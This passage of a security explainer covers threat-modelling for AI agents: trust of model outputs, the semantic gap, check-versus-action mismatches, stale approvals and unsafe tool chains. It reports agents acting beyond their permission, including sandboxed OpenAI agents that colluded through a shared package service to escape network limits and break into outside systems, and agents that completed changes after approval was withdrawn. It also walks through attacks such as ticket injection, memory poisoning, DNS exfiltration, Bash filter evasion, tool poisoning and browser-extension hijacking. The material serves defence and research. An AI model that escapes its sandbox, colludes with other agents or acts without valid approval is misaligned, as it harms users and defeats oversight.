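| Outgoing email | Everyone who can write to the model's input | The reply contains nothing private about other customers | Send email in the shop's name | Nobody | Unmet |

The engineers were right that only the model has the password to the summary store, and the store checks it. But the model writes each summary from a customer's ticket, so $W$ for the refund job includes anyone with a web browser. If a customer's ticket leads the model to record a £150 refund, the customer receives the money that night without using a password or contacting the refund job.

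The customer could also lie that somebody at the shop had promised £150 over the phone, and the model might record the promise as a refund due, even with no hidden instruction in the ticket. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent carries out exactly the steps the user wanted, and the money goes to the attacker.

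The unmet assumptions can also combine. Solved tickets may contain home addresses, which the model can find in the index and repeat in a reply to somebody else. A customer could make up a returns policy in a ticket, and once the shop's software has copied that ticket into the index, the model may apply the policy to other people's tickets.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a human support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it uses ordinary software to limit how much the worker can give away. The shop's £200 limit does the same, but it applies to each ticket, and a customer can submit many tickets.

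Before filling in the full table, you can run a quicker test recommended in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), which is to treat every model as a potential attacker and ask what it could reach. An attacker in the help-desk model's place could enter any refund in the store and send any email in the shop's name. This test exposes two of the unmet assumptions in a few minutes, but it doesn't show who could make the model behave that way, so the column of writers is still needed. In a later talk, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler combines the two in a grid, with the sources of the model's input on one side and the *sinks*, the components that use its output, on the other. Each cell records what someone who controls that source could do at that sink.

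### A model's output and its least trusted input

The refund team's mistake was to trust the summaries because it trusted the model. Brauchler gives the rule that it needed: one can trust a language model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". David C passes on a version that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes somebody's information should have only that person's privileges. If $\tau(x)$ is the trust that a piece of text deserves, then for a model that reads $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and writes $y$,

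$$\tau(y) \le \min_k \tau(x_k).$$

The sign is "at most" because a model can also make its own mistakes. In the help desk, the developers' instructions rank highest, followed by staff articles and then tickets. Every summary therefore ranks no higher than a ticket, however carefully the developers wrote their instructions.

The rule is this strict because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input determined a given sentence of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, concludes that for now one has to assume every input may have influenced every output. If software labels data by its source, each output must then carry the labels of all the inputs, and soon almost everything in the system carries every label.

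Designers of military computers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Under their "low-water mark" policy, a program's level of trust fell to that of the least trusted file it had read, and it could no longer change any file above that level. A program could lose the ability to change files it needed, and only a restart would restore it. A help-desk model under this policy would be unable to record refunds after opening its first ticket.

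Girrens and Wang tested the rule with a system that blocks any plan in which low-trust data would drive an action that requires high-trust data. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, blocking these plans helped reduce the success rate of one type of attack to zero. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside information. A help desk has to act on what customers write, so the shop can't forbid all refunds that begin with a ticket. But it can check refund requests against a source that customers can't write to, such as its own record of returned goods.

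*Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* offers a partial way around the rule. Ordinary code can convert an untrusted model's output into a restricted type, such as a whole number or a choice from a fixed list, before a trusted model reads it. A whole number cannot carry an instruction, so the trusted model is safe from prompt injection by this route. But the number may still be false. The refund field in the shop's summaries is already a number, and a false one is enough to cause a wrong refund.

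Suppose the shop instead adds a second model that reads each summary and decides whether the refund looks genuine. The customer's words reach this model too, either quoted in the summary or through their effect on its content, so the model's verdict deserves no more trust than the ticket. Deceiving two models is harder than deceiving one, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers combined separate attacks on a model and its guard and got past both.

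Checking the text before the first model reads it has the same weakness. OpenAI reports that "AI firewalls", which try to sort incoming text into attacks and ordinary content, usually miss well-developed attacks because they have to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. In tests with one user request, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time.

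The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. But Brauchler writes in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* that language models should never validate the output of language models. The agencies' advice is reasonable if the second agent is one layer among several, since it may still stop some attacks. The refund job's assumption should stay flagged on the map, though, because a customer can also influence the checker.

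### The semantic gap

The assumptions in the table concern refunds that the shop owes and details that other customers are not allowed to see. The software that could block an action usually works with simpler facts, such as that a program has read a file or opened a network connection. The *semantic gap* is this difference between the terms of a policy and the terms in which software can enforce it. For example, the shop's bank can see a request to pay £150 to a certain card, but not whether the customer returned the kettle.

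Conventional systems narrow the gap with layers. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, an operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser, which has more information about web pages, controls which site receives which cookies. An agent turns a plain-language request into a tool call with no layer in between. The meaning of words like "sensitive" also depends on the situation. A reply containing a home address is a leak if it goes to a stranger, but harmless if it goes to the person who lives there.

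Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a flaw of this kind. Its policy concerned data leaving the machine, but the software enforced a list of command names. The agent asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. To find a computer by name, ping first sends the name to a server that looks up its address. Hidden text in a code file could therefore get the agent to put a secret in the name, and the lookup would send the secret out.

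Monitoring at a lower level catches more commands but reveals less about their purpose. *AgentKernel* (2026) considers *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system. At that level, a file write that results from sound reasoning looks the same as one that results from a false entry in the agent's memory. But checking only the tool call can miss other programs that the tool's code starts or files that it opens. AgentKernel therefore checks the tool call and its origins first, then restricts the system calls that the tool can make.

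Other systems try to infer what an agent is doing from low-level traces. *Tether* (2026) records the system calls and network requests made by an agent's commands and infers actions such as read, copy and upload. For agents that operate a web browser, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) dismisses rules about clicks and keystrokes as nonsensical and recommends examining the messages that the browser sends to websites, since these show what a click did. Both methods can establish that an agent is uploading a file, but the system calls and messages may not show whether the user wanted the upload.

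Because of the semantic gap, a component belongs in the column for who checks only if it can observe the fact in question. The bank checks that the card number is valid, but this doesn't verify the assumption that the shop owes a refund. The model doesn't belong in the column either, so if the shop's only protection is a sentence telling the model never to promise refunds, the correct entry is "nobody". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in products already in use and found that 5 relied mainly on the model to obey a policy in its prompt. Users mostly write their rules in plain language and get this weak enforcement, while developers can write rules as code that a separate program applies.

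### Where maps go wrong

A map can be correct in every row and still omit a component that several others share. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI that involved such a component. The company was training and evaluating agents in separate *sandboxes*, closed environments with restricted network access, and had switched off some of the models' safeguards. All the agents could reach one service for downloading software packages. The service could send requests to the internet on their behalf, which made it a confused deputy, and an agent could leave data there for agents in other sandboxes. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents used the service to communicate with one another and get around the network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's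 research clusters.

The package service needed its own row in the map, with every agent listed as a writer and internet access as the service's authority. A map showing only each sandbox and its direct connections would have made the system look safe.

Developers also tend to overlook an agent's memory because it appears to belong to the user. ChatGPT's Mac app could save facts and preferences for later conversations. In an attack called SpAIware, text in a document or on a website caused the app to save an instruction in its memory. From then on, even if the user had closed the document weeks earlier, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation text.

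*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested how easily outside text can plant false memories about a user in an AI assistant. In the most successful setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored them 99.8% of the time. A stored memory does no harm until the assistant retrieves it and acts on it, so 99.8% is not the rate of successful attacks. The result does show the need to list everyone who can write to a memory store, including whoever wrote the web pages and documents that the assistant reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks.

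People who approve actions belong on the map too. Suppose a supervisor at the shop confirms each refund after reading the model's summary. The supervisor's input then comes from the model, and through it from the customer. A supervisor who reads in the summary that the kettle came back broken has no reason to object. Brauchler gives a more extreme example, in which a person is asked to approve a friend request while the model calls a function that transfers money. An approver can act as a check only with access to information the model did not write.

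Software and hardware faults beneath a model can also disable a filter that the rest of the system relies on, so the machines and libraries that run the filter need their own rows.

Even a complete map goes out of date. Vendors update their tools, and *Clawed and Dangerous* warns that a tool may do more than its description declares. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example similar to the help desk. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up without a thorough review. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on the permissions it stored at start-up. The attacker uses this access to change accounts and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

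In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output, although nobody decided that they should. Developers therefore need to revisit the map when a vendor changes a component, when somebody grants a new permission, and when a new program starts to read an existing store. At the invented shop, the summary store's own row would have looked the same after the refund team arrived, even though a false summary could now lead to a £200 payout instead of just spoiling a monthly report.

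## When a check and an action read the input differently

A system map can list a checker for every assumption and still miss a vulnerability, because the component that acts on an input may interpret it differently from the component that checked it. In the XZ Utils case, for example, anyone who reviewed the repository read different files from the ones Linux distributions compiled.

Let $r_c(x)$ be the checker's interpretation of an input $x$, and $r_a(x)$ the actor's. The check establishes that $r_c(x)$ is safe, while the system relies on $r_a(x)$ being safe. An attacker therefore looks for an $x$ such that

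$$\mathrm{safe}(r_c(x)) \ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{safe}(r_a(x)).$$

A stricter check may remove some of these inputs, but others will usually remain for as long as the two interpretations can differ.

### Network monitors and web servers

Computers send data over the internet in packets, which the receiver reassembles. A network intrusion detection system reads the packets as they pass, reassembles them itself, and raises an alarm if the result looks like an attack. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham explained how an attacker could make the detection system and the target reassemble the same traffic differently. *IDS Evasion Part I* (2011) summarises the paper's two main methods. In an insertion attack, the detection system accepts a packet that the target rejects, and in an evasion attack, the detection system rejects a packet that the target accepts.

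Packets, for instance, carry a checksum that lets the receiver detect damage in transit. If the target verifies checksums and the monitor doesn't, an attacker can mix in junk packets with wrong checksums. The monitor includes the junk in its copy and finds no match for any known attack, while the target discards the junk and receives the attack intact.

The monitor's makers could fix this by verifying checksums, but Ptacek and Newsham argued that the traffic alone does not contain enough information to determine what the target will do with it. If two packets carry different data for the same position, some operating systems keep the first version and others keep the second. A monitor would need information about which system the target runs, which a longer list of known attacks would not provide.

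*HTTP request smuggling* exploits a similar disagreement between web servers. Many sites have a front-end server that checks requests and forwards the permitted ones to a back-end server, often sending several visitors' requests over one connection. In HTTP/1.1, a widely used version of the web's protocol, the sender can mark where a request ends either by stating the length of its data or by sending the data in chunks, finishing with an empty one. If a request does both and the two conflict, the front end may follow one and the back end the other. The front end then approves the whole message as one request, while the back end treats the last part as the start of a second request, which the front end never checked separately.

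### Command filters and Bash

Coding agents do much of their work by sending commands to a *shell*, a program that interprets commands and runs them. Bash, a common shell, rewrites each command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any command nested inside another to insert its output. Some agents try to block dangerous commands with a filter that searches for forbidden patterns in the command as the model wrote it, but Bash runs the rewritten version.

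*GuardFall*, a June 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, examined eleven popular open-source agents and found that ten left a way for harmful commands to reach the shell. Only five of the ten had a text filter in the tested configuration. Three of these, Hermes, opencode and Goose, matched patterns against the raw text of the command. Hermes's thirty patterns failed against all five kinds of disguise that Adversa AI tried, while opencode missed 16 of 16 test commands and Goose 22 of 23. Cline and Roo Code split the command into words first and did much better, missing 2 of 13 and 4 of 18. Of the other five agents, three relied on a person to approve commands, and two ran them in a disposable container that a documented setting could turn off.

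Adding patterns to the filter helps little because Bash's interpretation depends on more than the text $x$. That interpretation is better written as $r_a(x, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ includes variable values, the files on the machine and the output of other programs. The filter receives only $x$. There can also be unlimited ways to write a forbidden command that Bash interprets identically, and the filter catches only those that match a pattern someone thought of. Adversa AI judged that a filter with thirty patterns failed at the same rate as one with three.

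In one of Adversa AI's five kinds of disguise, the check and the action read the text the same way. Many ordinary programs can delete or overwrite files when given the right option, and a filter may identify the program and its options correctly but have no rule for their effect, which better parsing does not fix.

Continue, the eleventh agent, parses the command before judging it:

1. It splits the text into words as Bash would, which removes misleading quotation marks.
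2. If the command contains a variable, it asks the user for permission.
3. It examines nested commands separately and never treats the whole command more leniently than the part inside.
4. If the command sends data to a program that would execute it, such as another shell, it asks for permission.
5. It compares the result with a list of destructive commands, which it refuses whatever the user's settings.

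Continue hands many of the uncertain cases to a person instead of trying to predict every value that Bash will insert. None of Adversa AI's 21 disguised commands got through without a request for permission, though the researchers note that gaps remain for commands nested inside quoted arguments and for many programs with destructive options. Bash still interprets the command after Continue checks it, so the two parsers have to agree.

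The design also asks people to approve harmless commands, such as one that creates a folder named after the current month. Users of Continue's command-line version can turn off permission requests with an automatic mode. In that mode, 18 of 24 harmful commands ran or would have run, and Continue blocked the other six because they were on its list of destructive commands.

These attacks work only if the model writes the harmful command and nobody has to approve it. The model in Adversa AI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused direct requests to delete files but wrote similar commands when they looked like a routine part of a project. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes the lead researcher, Omer Ben Simon, saying that automatic approval is the default in the automated pipelines that build and test software. In one laboratory test, an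 agent called Plandex ran a project's tests, which triggered a step in the build file that deleted the user's cloud passwords. Even a perfect parser would have found only a command to run the tests. Adversa AI reports no replies from the agents' maintainers.

### What a person sees and what a model reads

A person who approves a document for a model usually looks at it on a screen, whereas the model may receive text extracted from the file. The person can't see white text on a white background, but it reaches the model like any other text. Images can cause the same problem because many applications shrink large ones before passing them to a model, and an attacker can prepare an image containing text that becomes legible only after shrinking.

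A model can also approve one action while the browser performs another. Researchers at the security company LayerX changed the label on a "Share" button to "Request Feedback", according to Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data*. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, clicked the button. The model could judge the button only by its label, but the browser ran the function attached to it.

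In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported two attacks that use the descriptions of MCP tools, which a model reads to work out when and how to call each tool. In the first, called *tool poisoning*, the description contains hidden instructions, which can tell the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool. Users could miss these instructions because applications often showed them only a short summary while giving the model the full text. In the second, the server replaces a harmless description with a malicious one after the user has approved the tool. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them.

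A stored hash of the approved description would reveal the replacement but not the hidden instruction. The hash will still match if the user approved the description without seeing all of it.

Approval screens for commands have had similar flaws. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about agent products doing something that an approval did not cover. The advisories come from the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In one, Cursor showed the user a command but not all of its arguments, the words that specify what the command acts on and how, and OpenClaw had a similar flaw. The collection includes only flaws that the vendors have fixed. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are across the industry.

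In 12 of the 17 cases, the product approved too little information to determine what it would run, and nothing changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval was outdated by the time the product used it.

### Approval that goes out of date

A *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw occurs when a program checks a fact and then acts on it after the fact has changed. In the classic case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file. Programmers avoid this by opening the file once and using that open file for both the check and the action.

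Agents are slow enough that an attacker can easily change an input between the check and the action. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In 56 of them, one step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. Combining two vulnerable tool calls into one cut the average time between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three of the study's defences in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%, a difference of two or three tasks.

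A web page can change while a browser agent is deciding what to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked at a position on the screen hit pop-ups that had just covered the intended button. Three agents that identified the button by its place in the page's code avoided this. But all ten failed when the button stayed the same and the information around it changed. In one task, the user wanted a ticket for $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it.

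Jiang and colleagues then gave one of the agents a program that watched the page and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the program and in none with it, over ten attempts at each case. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The program left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its last check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in a single step. It can also stop an agent unnecessarily on a page where the advertisements keep changing.

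Santos-Grueiro studied what agents do when someone withdraws an approval mid-task. Five models each worked through 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a support ticket. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. After the agent's first preparatory step, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice with the result of that step, and some had a tool to look up the current status. With two kinds of change per task, each model had 36 runs under each arrangement. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority.

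| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safeguards against hacking blocked some of its requests. The "no signal" column makes the models look worse than it should, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, an ordinary look at the ticket or page would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

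The three strongest models followed the rule almost perfectly when they received a notice. But somebody can withdraw an approval just after the agent last checks it, so the service that makes the change has to check the approval in the same step. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed software bugs and then published the result. After approval had been withdrawn, the publishing service accepted all 12 releases from these three models when it checked only that the code was the expected version, and none when it also checked the approval as it published. In 11 of the 12 runs where the service refused the release, the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

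An approval can go out of date even when no outsider is involved. In another test, all five models asked for two changes to the same ticket at once, and a reviewer approved both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change produced version 8, but LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, still carried out the second because its approval feature did not recheck the ticket.

### A click without a user

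Claude for Chrome can read a user's email and documents. In April 2026, LayerX found that it accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts injected by other extensions. Anthropic responded in May by adding permission prompts and limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that these changes limited the possible requests without restricting who could make them.

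Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Clicking a certain button on claude.ai started a task. The company Manifold Security discovered that the extension checked which button was clicked but not whether a person had clicked it, although browsers mark clicks that come from a script. Another extension could therefore create the button and click it, and the first extension would start the task as though the user had requested it.

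Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user still had to approve the task, and 9.6 when the user had switched on "Act without asking", which let the task run without approval. According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because LayerX's earlier one already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold also reported that a setting in the web address of the extension's side panel could turn off permission requests. Anthropic replied that only the extension sets that address, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found both pieces of code unchanged. There was no patch as of 14 July. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the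 extension left beta in late August.

Manifold proposed a one-line fix that ignores clicks made by scripts. This would stop the attack as demonstrated, but an extension that can create the button can also label it "Close" and wait for the user to click it, so that a real click triggers an action the user didn't intend.

A later case had the same weakness at the approval step. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop app, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman's report *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) describes how a browser extension on claude.ai could use Dispatch to send such tasks as if it were the user. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that in Weizman's test, Claude first hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package but went ahead after a follow-up message in the user's name. The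 permission requests appeared on the web page the extension controlled, and the extension's script clicked every "Allow" button. If the requests had appeared only in the desktop app, the script probably could not have reached them.

Anthropic accepted Weizman's report in May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. In October it told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. As of early November, the feature was closed to new users, but some existing users could temporarily keep using it. Weizman expects the same attack to work on two other Claude features but has not yet published a test of either.

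Other companies' products have had related flaws. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one extension took over the web page from which a browser's built-in assistant accepts commands. The attack worked on five products, including Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Google fixed the flaw in January and Microsoft in July. All these attacks require a harmful or compromised extension in the user's browser, and the researchers report them as demonstrations, with no known victims.

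### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can look for this kind of mismatch by asking, at every approval step, whether the actor receives the same object that the checker approved. It helps to list the approved object beside the received one, as in these cases from Santos-Grueiro's collection.

| Product | What the user or policy approved | What the product used |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An entry for an MCP server | The entry's command, which somebody had edited later |
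| OpenClaw | A command to run a script | The script with new contents |
| OpenClaw | A command in one directory | The same command in another directory |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The latest code from a branch with the same name |
| Claude Code | A folder that the user trusted | Automatic commands from another folder |

In most of these rows, the check and the action use the same name, and the product treated that as proof that they refer to the same object. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is for each approval to specify the operation, its target and a hash of its contents. The service compares all three with the actual request when it carries out the change.

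The service also has to check every condition against the same approval. Suppose Ana approved a change to version 7 of a ticket, and her approval still stands. Ben approved the same change to version 8, the current version, but later withdrew his approval. If the service checks separately whether a valid approval exists and whether anyone approved version 8, Ana's approval satisfies the first check and Ben's satisfies the second, even though nobody currently approves the change to version 8.

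For requests that start with an event such as a click, the object has to include who made the request. Otherwise Claude for Chrome would pass the test, since it acted on the same click that it checked.

Exact approvals also block some legitimate work. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the version of a whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read cancelled them. When sixteen programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because the first change created a new version and the other fifteen approvals were for the old one.

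## Searching for unsafe combinations before release

Comparing a check with the action it protects tests only one link at a time. Every link in a product can pass while some sequence of components still gives an outsider access that no single component would, so developers also have to search for unsafe combinations. Mathematicians found in the 1980s that testing the parts more thoroughly doesn't remove the need for this search.

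### Secure parts and an insecure whole

The US Department of Defense wanted computers that could hold secret and public information at once, and it spent several billion dollars on the research. Researchers first had to define a leak. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed *noninterference* in 1982. Under this definition, deleting every secret input from a session must leave everything that an uncleared user sees unchanged. If $w$ is the sequence of inputs and $w_{\text{low}}$ is the same sequence without the secret ones, then for every $w$

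$$\mathrm{out}_{\text{low}}(w) = \mathrm{out}_{\text{low}}(w_{\text{low}}).$$

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) points out that this works only if the inputs completely determine the outputs. Researchers adapted the idea to systems that involve chance. One version, *deducibility security*, requires that an uncleared user can never rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs from what they see.

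McCullough showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that two systems that each have a secrecy property of this kind can still leak information when connected. *Outline for May 19, 1997*, a set of UC Davis lecture notes, gives an example with two machines that count messages.

Machine A receives secret messages from a cleared user. It also exchanges secret messages with the outside world, and their number varies at random. When it stops, it shows an uncleared user whether the total number of messages was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the cleared user, because the outside messages could have made the total odd or even whatever the cleared user sent. Machine B counts in the same way but has no cleared user of its own, and each machine is secure when used alone.

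Now connect them, so that each is the other's outside world. Let $u$ be the number of messages from the cleared user and $m$ the number that pass between the machines. A counts both kinds and B counts only the second:

$$p_A = (u + m) \bmod 2, \qquad p_B = m \bmod 2.$$

The two answers differ exactly when $u$ is odd. An uncleared user who sees both learns one bit about the secret messages, and a malicious program with the cleared user's permissions could repeat this to send out a whole file. A's secrecy depended on nobody revealing anything about its outside messages, but B revealed something about them.

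A single device can fail in this way if its output returns to its input. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel security* describes an encryption device with two secret inputs, $H_1$ and $H_2$. It combines them with a random string $R$ and publishes

$$L = H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 wherever two bits differ, so that applying the same string twice cancels it. Without $R$, the published text is meaningless. The device also sends $R$ out on a secret channel for the intended recipient. If somebody plugs that channel into the second input, then $H_2 = R$, the two copies cancel, and the device publishes $H_1$ unencrypted.

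Feedback of this kind causes most of the problems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems preserves noninterference as long as there is no feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that many secrecy properties survive when one system simply feeds the next, but only a few survive when the systems form a loop. Designers can also require each part to have a stricter property, such as restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990) defined in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. If each system has this property, the connected whole has it too.

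Neither remedy suits agents well. An agent runs in a loop, because each tool result goes back to the model, and a developer can't prove a strict property of a component whose output carries no guarantees. The problem also affects ordinary programs. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that the secrecy condition enforced by practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow can fail when two programs run side by side.

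### The size of the search

If the parts can't settle the question, a tester has to examine sequences of them. With $n$ tools, the number of ordered sequences of $k$ different tools is

$$n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1).$$

Nine tools give 72 ordered pairs, 504 ordered triples and 3,024 sequences of four. Order matters because writing a file and then running it is different from running it and then writing it. With 22 tools, there are 462 ordered pairs and 175,560 sequences of four. These counts leave out repeated uses of a tool and the different arguments each call might have.

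Most of these sequences are harmless, but the source code doesn't show which ones are. For a conventional program, an analyser can draw a *call graph*, showing which functions call which others, and follow data along it. The tools on an MCP server don't call one another. The model connects them at run time through files, browser sessions or the conversation, so the source code doesn't contain the links.

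*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool refuses any command that contains a forbidden word, such as the one for deleting files. An attacker can use the second tool to write the forbidden command to a file, then ask the first to run that file. This request passes the filter because it contains only a harmless file name. An analyser with the complete source code of both tools would find no connection between them.

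### How SCAN-MCP searches a server

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find such sequences automatically. A language model proposes links, and ordinary code discards those that fail certain tests.

SCAN-MCP first has to find the tools. Programmers register them in many different ways, so it looks for common patterns and asks a model which function implements each tool. It accepts the answer only if the function is at the location the model gave, is in the server's own code, and is tied to that tool by the surrounding code. It leaves out any tool that it can't match to a function.

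It then *slices* the code, keeping each tool's function and the local functions it calls, directly or indirectly. Calls to outside libraries remain as labelled stubs. This way, the model analyses a short text instead of a whole repository.

The model infers *sources* and *sinks* from each slice. Sources are where data enters the tool, and sinks are operations that could do harm, such as running a command or sending a network request. The model has to choose their types from a fixed list and cite the code. Researchers checked these labels by hand and found that 96% were correct.

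The next step is to build the graph. For every ordered pair of tools, A and B, the model answers two yes-or-no questions: could something that A produces or changes become input to B, and could A create a condition that B needs? If either answer is yes, an arrow is added from A to B. The model is given only the tools' names and summaries at this point, which keeps the cost low. On a server with 22 tools, each pair cost about $0.0004, or 19 cents for all 462.

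Ordinary code then follows the arrows and keeps a path only if it

- starts at a tool that takes untrusted input,
- ends at a tool with a dangerous sink,
- includes at least one arrow that carries data,
- has at most four tools, with none repeated.

The file-writing example passes all of these because the attacker supplies the text, the file carries it to the second tool, and that tool runs commands.

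For each remaining path, the model gets the code of the tools involved and drafts a test that lists the calls to make, their inputs and a visible effect to look for, such as a new marker file. Zha and colleagues call the result a *reported finding*. It becomes a *confirmed finding* only after a person sets up the server in an isolated virtual machine, makes the calls and observes the predicted effect.

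### What SCAN-MCP found

The researchers collected public MCP servers between April and July 2025. After removing duplicates and servers without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP could not match about 11% of the tools to their code. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 concerned chains of two or more tools.

Nobody could test all of those by hand, so the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and marketplace. SCAN-MCP had produced 150 reports on these servers, and analysts confirmed 124 of them, including 19 of the 20 chains. Some of the other reports went unconfirmed only because the analysts lacked an account or storage service that the server needed.

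The researchers then checked whether the 19 confirmed chains depended on the combination. They returned each server to its starting state and tried to produce the same effect with the last tool alone, using ordinary, repeated and encoded inputs. They failed in all 19 cases. Other inputs might have worked, but a tester who had examined only the last tool would probably have approved it.

One confirmed chain used three tools on a server that automates a web browser. The first opened an attacker's page, the second clicked the page's button for choosing a file, and the third uploaded a private file from the user's machine. The maker of a widely used server of this kind at first considered the report outside its security scope. About two weeks later, it fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file paths.

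Zha and colleagues also ran other analysers and versions of SCAN-MCP with one part removed on the 100 servers. The table shows how many reports analysts confirmed.

| Analyser | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 |
| SCAN-MCP without slicing | 46 of 215 | None reported |
| SCAN-MCP without its filters on proposals | 141 of 423 | 27 of 96 |
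| The same main model reading whole repositories | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 |
| Semgrep, which matches code against rules | 27 of 141 | None reported |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's model-based analyser | 70 of 191 | None reported |

As the third row shows, the filters that raised the confirmation rate removed 369 reports, 44 of which were real, including eight chains. A marketplace that screens thousands of servers may accept that loss to save its analysts' time. A bank about to release one agent probably should not, since missing a chain would do it far more harm than checking a few more reports. Nobody knows how many real chains every version missed.

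Most of the 8,422 reports are unconfirmed, and several can describe the same defect, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities. Nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain, which is the closest figure to a measure of prevalence. An analyst confirmed a chain by making the calls directly, as an attacker with access to the tools could, so the tests did not establish whether a stranger's email could get a model to make the same calls.

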